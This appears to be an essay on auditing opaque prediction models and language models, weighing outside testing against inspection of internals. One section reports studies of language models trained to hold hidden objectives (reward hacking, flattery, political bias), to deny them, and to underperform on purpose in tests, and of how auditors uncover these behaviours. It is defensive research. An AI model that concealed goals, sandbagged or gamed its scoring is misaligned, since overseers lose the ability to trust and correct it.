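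Language models can run long series of experiments, and several studies have used them to compare testing a tool from outside with inspecting its internals. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In most networks they planted one odd relationship, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to work out what each network had learned.

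In some runs, Astra received a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and had no tools. It found the planted relationship every time in networks with 353 weights. In networks with 3,457 weights, it found one kind of relationship in only one run out of three. When Astra could write and run calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 runs that had one, in networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when its calculations could use only the network's predictions as when they could also use the weights.

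The weights probably added so little because the planted relationships were patterns in the predictions. To find such a pattern from the weights, an auditor has to calculate what the network predicts for various patients, and running the network gives the same predictions. Access to the weights should matter more when queries are scarce. Liu and Yang describe a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which an auditor with limited queries and no calculator did worse than one that read the weights.

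Liu and Yang also made one network underestimate the risk for women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients. With the calculator, Astra identified the group in all three runs with the weights and all three without. Repairing a network requires its weights, and Astra was worse at this than at identifying the group. Even with the calculator, when it raised the predicted risk for these women, it changed the predictions for everyone else by more than Liu and Yang allowed. A short program written to make the repair did slightly better.

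Their second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), used records from a real trial of stroke treatments. They trained eight models and made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw. In eight copies the flaw reversed the effect of an established risk factor, the same kind of error as the one about asthma. Astra audited every model three times through queries alone, without knowing which models had flaws.

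Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including 21 of the 24 runs with a reversed risk factor. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversal. However, Liu and Yang had told Astra which three kinds of problem to look for, and a script they wrote with the same knowledge found all 24 flaws.

Astra also reported many problems that didn't matter or didn't exist. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of these described real effects that were too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model at all. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. A hospital using such an auditor would need to check each report, which it could do with further queries.

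An accurate description of a model may still be a poor guide to patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. Much of what the models had learned beyond the established risk factors was noise, which Astra also described accurately.

Both studies used conditions in which querying a model is more likely to reveal a flaw. The models had at most 25 inputs, and the planted flaws mostly changed predictions for at least several patients in every hundred. An auditor who relied on queries would almost certainly miss a flaw that appeared for only one combination of settings in a billion. An auditor who could see the weights might find it, but neither study tested this.

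### Language models with hidden behaviours

The input to a language model is far more varied than a table of patient records, so inspection might help more. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training was scored. Four teams with different levels of access to the model then tried to identify the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

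Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, that team would be the one with the least access a quarter of the time by chance. The teams may also have differed in skill, and nobody could repeat the exercise with the same people once they knew the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the auditor instead of the human teams. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained the models not to admit it. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

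With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best with tools in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the model being investigated. The most successful of these tools had the investigated model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and with it the auditor succeeded in 58% of runs. None of the tools that used the model's internals did as well.

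The internal tools read or altered activations, the numbers a network calculates while it processes text. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when researchers had instilled the behaviour with documents describing it and used the milder of two methods to discourage confessions. When researchers had used the stronger method, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

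More information can make an auditor worse if much of it is misleading. One tool altered a model's activations to try to make the model more honest. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these reports. The auditor's success rate fell to 22.3% with this tool.

One model had learned to criticise regulation of AI. The auditor found this behaviour in one run out of 16 by conversation alone. When it could also see a list of concepts active inside the network, it noticed several related to regulation, asked about them and found the behaviour in eight runs. It did better still with either of two tools that generated varied prompts, finding the behaviour in 15 runs.

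Outside access is not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which outside access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose in tests. Models that can recognise a test pose the same problem. However, behaviours that researchers plant through a little extra training may leave unusually clear traces in a network, which should have made the internal tools look more effective than they would be in practice.

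Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Google's model Gemma explained a short program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it.

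The researchers collected many such experiments and asked another language model to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the behaviour. The predictor always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of three tools that describe activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, even though all three had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier studies.

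The tools usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they hardly ever indicated that one caused the other. One tool's descriptions stated such a link for only 0.6% of the changes that did affect the behaviour. Unlike an engineer who sees a spring in a toaster and knows what springs do, someone who finds the concept "minimum" active in a network doesn't know what difference it makes to the answer.

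Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, because it could then have run the experiment instead of predicting the result. Their study therefore tests only observation. A researcher with access to the internals can also switch parts off and see what changes, as Pfungst did with the questioner's movements, but the study provides no evidence about how well that works.

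### Explanations added afterwards

Many developers leave an opaque system as it is and add a second program to explain it. Durán describes one called LIME, which fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single case. If the system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The list is easy to read, but it comes from the simple model and may not describe how the system made its prediction.

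An explanation can match a system's predictions in almost every case and still omit something the user needs to know. Suppose a network predicts deaths from age, blood pressure and asthma, and 3% of patients have asthma. A simple model offered as an explanation of the network could use only age and blood pressure and still match its predictions for the other 97%. A doctor who read that explanation would not learn how the network uses asthma, so she could miss a potentially fatal error in its predictions for asthmatic patients.

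Explanations can also be right about one case and wrong about others. When Astra had to read large networks without a calculator, it sometimes worked out how fast the prediction changed around one average patient and applied that rate to everybody. The rate was correct for the average patient, but extending it to other patients led Astra to infer effects that did not exist.

Developers can make an explanation more faithful by making it longer. In the stroke study, Astra wrote a simpler model to stand in for each model it audited. These simpler models accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the originals' predicted risks on average, but they typically had 128 terms. An analyst's version had 42 terms and accounted for 95.9%. Few doctors would read 128 terms, so Liu and Yang treat such a model as a description to test, not one to take in at a glance.

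The explanation a language model gives in words can be just as unfaithful. Writing for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers note that a model's stated reasons may not be reliably related to the calculation behind its answer. They add that people similarly make up plausible reasons after a choice, without meaning to deceive anyone, because they often have no access to what caused it.

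Chater and Myers conclude that we should treat an AI system as we treat other people, by asking for reasons, challenging them and checking whether the answers stay consistent. This can expose bad reasoning, but consistency is fairly weak evidence of faithfulness, because a system could give the same false account every time. Chater and Myers accept that a system might pass all these checks and still be unreliable. Changing the facts and watching what happens is a better test than asking the system what would happen. Gemma's answer improved when the researchers renamed the parameters, so they could identify the cause without relying on Gemma's explanation.

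An explanation of why a patient is at high risk doesn't usually let the doctor confirm that the risk is high, whereas a certifying algorithm's witness lets the user confirm that its output is correct.

### Readable models or reliable ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and use readable ones instead. If an added explanation matched the original model in every case, she pointed out, nobody would need the original. If it doesn't, it is wrong about some cases, and users may not know which. She also doubted that readable models are less accurate, though mainly for data with meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure.

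The pneumonia results support her on accuracy, since the readable model did slightly better than the opaque ones. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, a readable model was about as accurate as the best opaque one. But that model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read even if each is clear on its own. Caruana and colleagues looked at six terms for each of three patients, which would be a poor way to find an error like the one about asthma.

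In 2021 Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma used computational reliabilism to defend doctors' reliance on opaque medical algorithms. They added that a trustworthy result doesn't settle what a doctor should do, because questions about responsibility and the patient's wishes remain.

The asthma case looks like a counterexample to Durán and Jongsma's view, because the neural networks were the most accurate programs available and still dangerous. Durán and Jongsma could reply that accuracy on old records is not enough to justify trust. Durán notes elsewhere that Ptolemy's model predicted the planets' positions well but got their motions wrong. An expert could have found the problem with the networks by querying them to check whether they treated known risk factors sensibly.

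This reply works, but it makes reliability harder to establish than it first seemed. The hospital has to know how a program will perform once doctors act on its advice, and it can't learn this from old records. The hospital would need either a trial in which some doctors use the program and others don't, as London recommends for opaque medical systems, or somebody who understands the program and the hospital well enough to foresee what will go wrong.

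When a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, Rudin's advice seems clearly right, because the hospital gets a chance to catch errors without losing accuracy. The choice is harder when the opaque model is more accurate. If it would save ten more patients in every thousand, a hospital that rejects it needs some reason to think that hidden errors would kill at least as many. The researchers in the 1990s had such a reason, because they had already found one hidden error and had no good way of looking for others.

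### What people do with an explanation

People tend to overestimate how well they understand familiar devices. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities.

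People may mistake being able to see a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together. If so, showing someone the inside of a tool could increase their confidence more than their understanding. A user can test her understanding of a tool by writing down what she expects it to do with a few unusual inputs and then trying them.

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's internals helps people use it. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple model's predictions. Some also saw which features the model used and how much weight it gave each one. Seeing the internals of a model with few features helped people predict what it would do, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. People who saw the internals were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers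 suspected that the extra numbers had distracted them.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, also provide little evidence that explanations improve decisions. Max Schemmer and colleagues found in 2022 that people who received explanations with an AI system's advice did no better on average than people who received only the advice. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reported in 2024 that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, and that adding explanations made no clear difference.

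These findings give reason to doubt that showing the internals to every user will prevent mistakes, but they don't count much against what the pneumonia researchers did. Participants in the apartment experiment had to use the model's internals while judging one apartment after another. The pneumonia researchers could study their model for as long as they liked before any hospital used it, and they only had to find errors that would affect many patients.

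### When looking inside pays

Whether an inspection is worth its cost depends mainly on how much damage a defect could do. Suppose a tool has a 2% chance of a defect that would cost its owner 10,000. An inspection costs 100 and finds 70% of such defects in time to prevent the loss. Then

expected gain = chance of a defect × share found × loss − cost of inspection

= 0.02 × 0.7 × 10,000 − 100 = 40

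If the defect would cost only 20, the inspection prevents an average loss of 0.28 but still costs 100. It is therefore not worth opening a cheap toaster that might burn some bread. With these chances, an inspection is worthwhile only if the defect would cost more than about 7,140.

False alarms can easily wipe out a gain of 40. Suppose the inspector also condemns 5% of sound tools, and the owner spends 500 to replace each condemned tool. Replacing sound tools costs 24.50 on average and replacing defective ones costs 7, so the gain falls to 8.50. If the inspector condemns 10% of sound tools, inspection loses money. An auditor like Astra, which listed problems in most of the models without planted flaws, is therefore worth much more to someone who can cheaply check its reports.

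An inspection is also worth less if ordinary tests would have found the same defects. Suppose the tool has already passed a test that finds 30% of defects. If the inspection finds exactly the defects that the test misses, its expected gain is about 41. If it finds all the defects that the test does and some others, it now loses about 20 on average. Tests on hospital records could never have exposed the error about asthma, so reading the program's rules was worth doing however well it had scored.

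The cost per tool falls when many people own the same design. If 1,000 toasters share a design with a 2% chance of a defect that would cost each owner 20, one inspection has an expected gain of

0.02 × 0.7 × 20 × 1,000 − 100 = 180

No single owner should pay to have a toaster inspected, but a consumer magazine could inspect one and publish the result for everybody. This works only for defects in the design, because if the magazine finds a cracked spring in its toaster, others of the same model may be fine.
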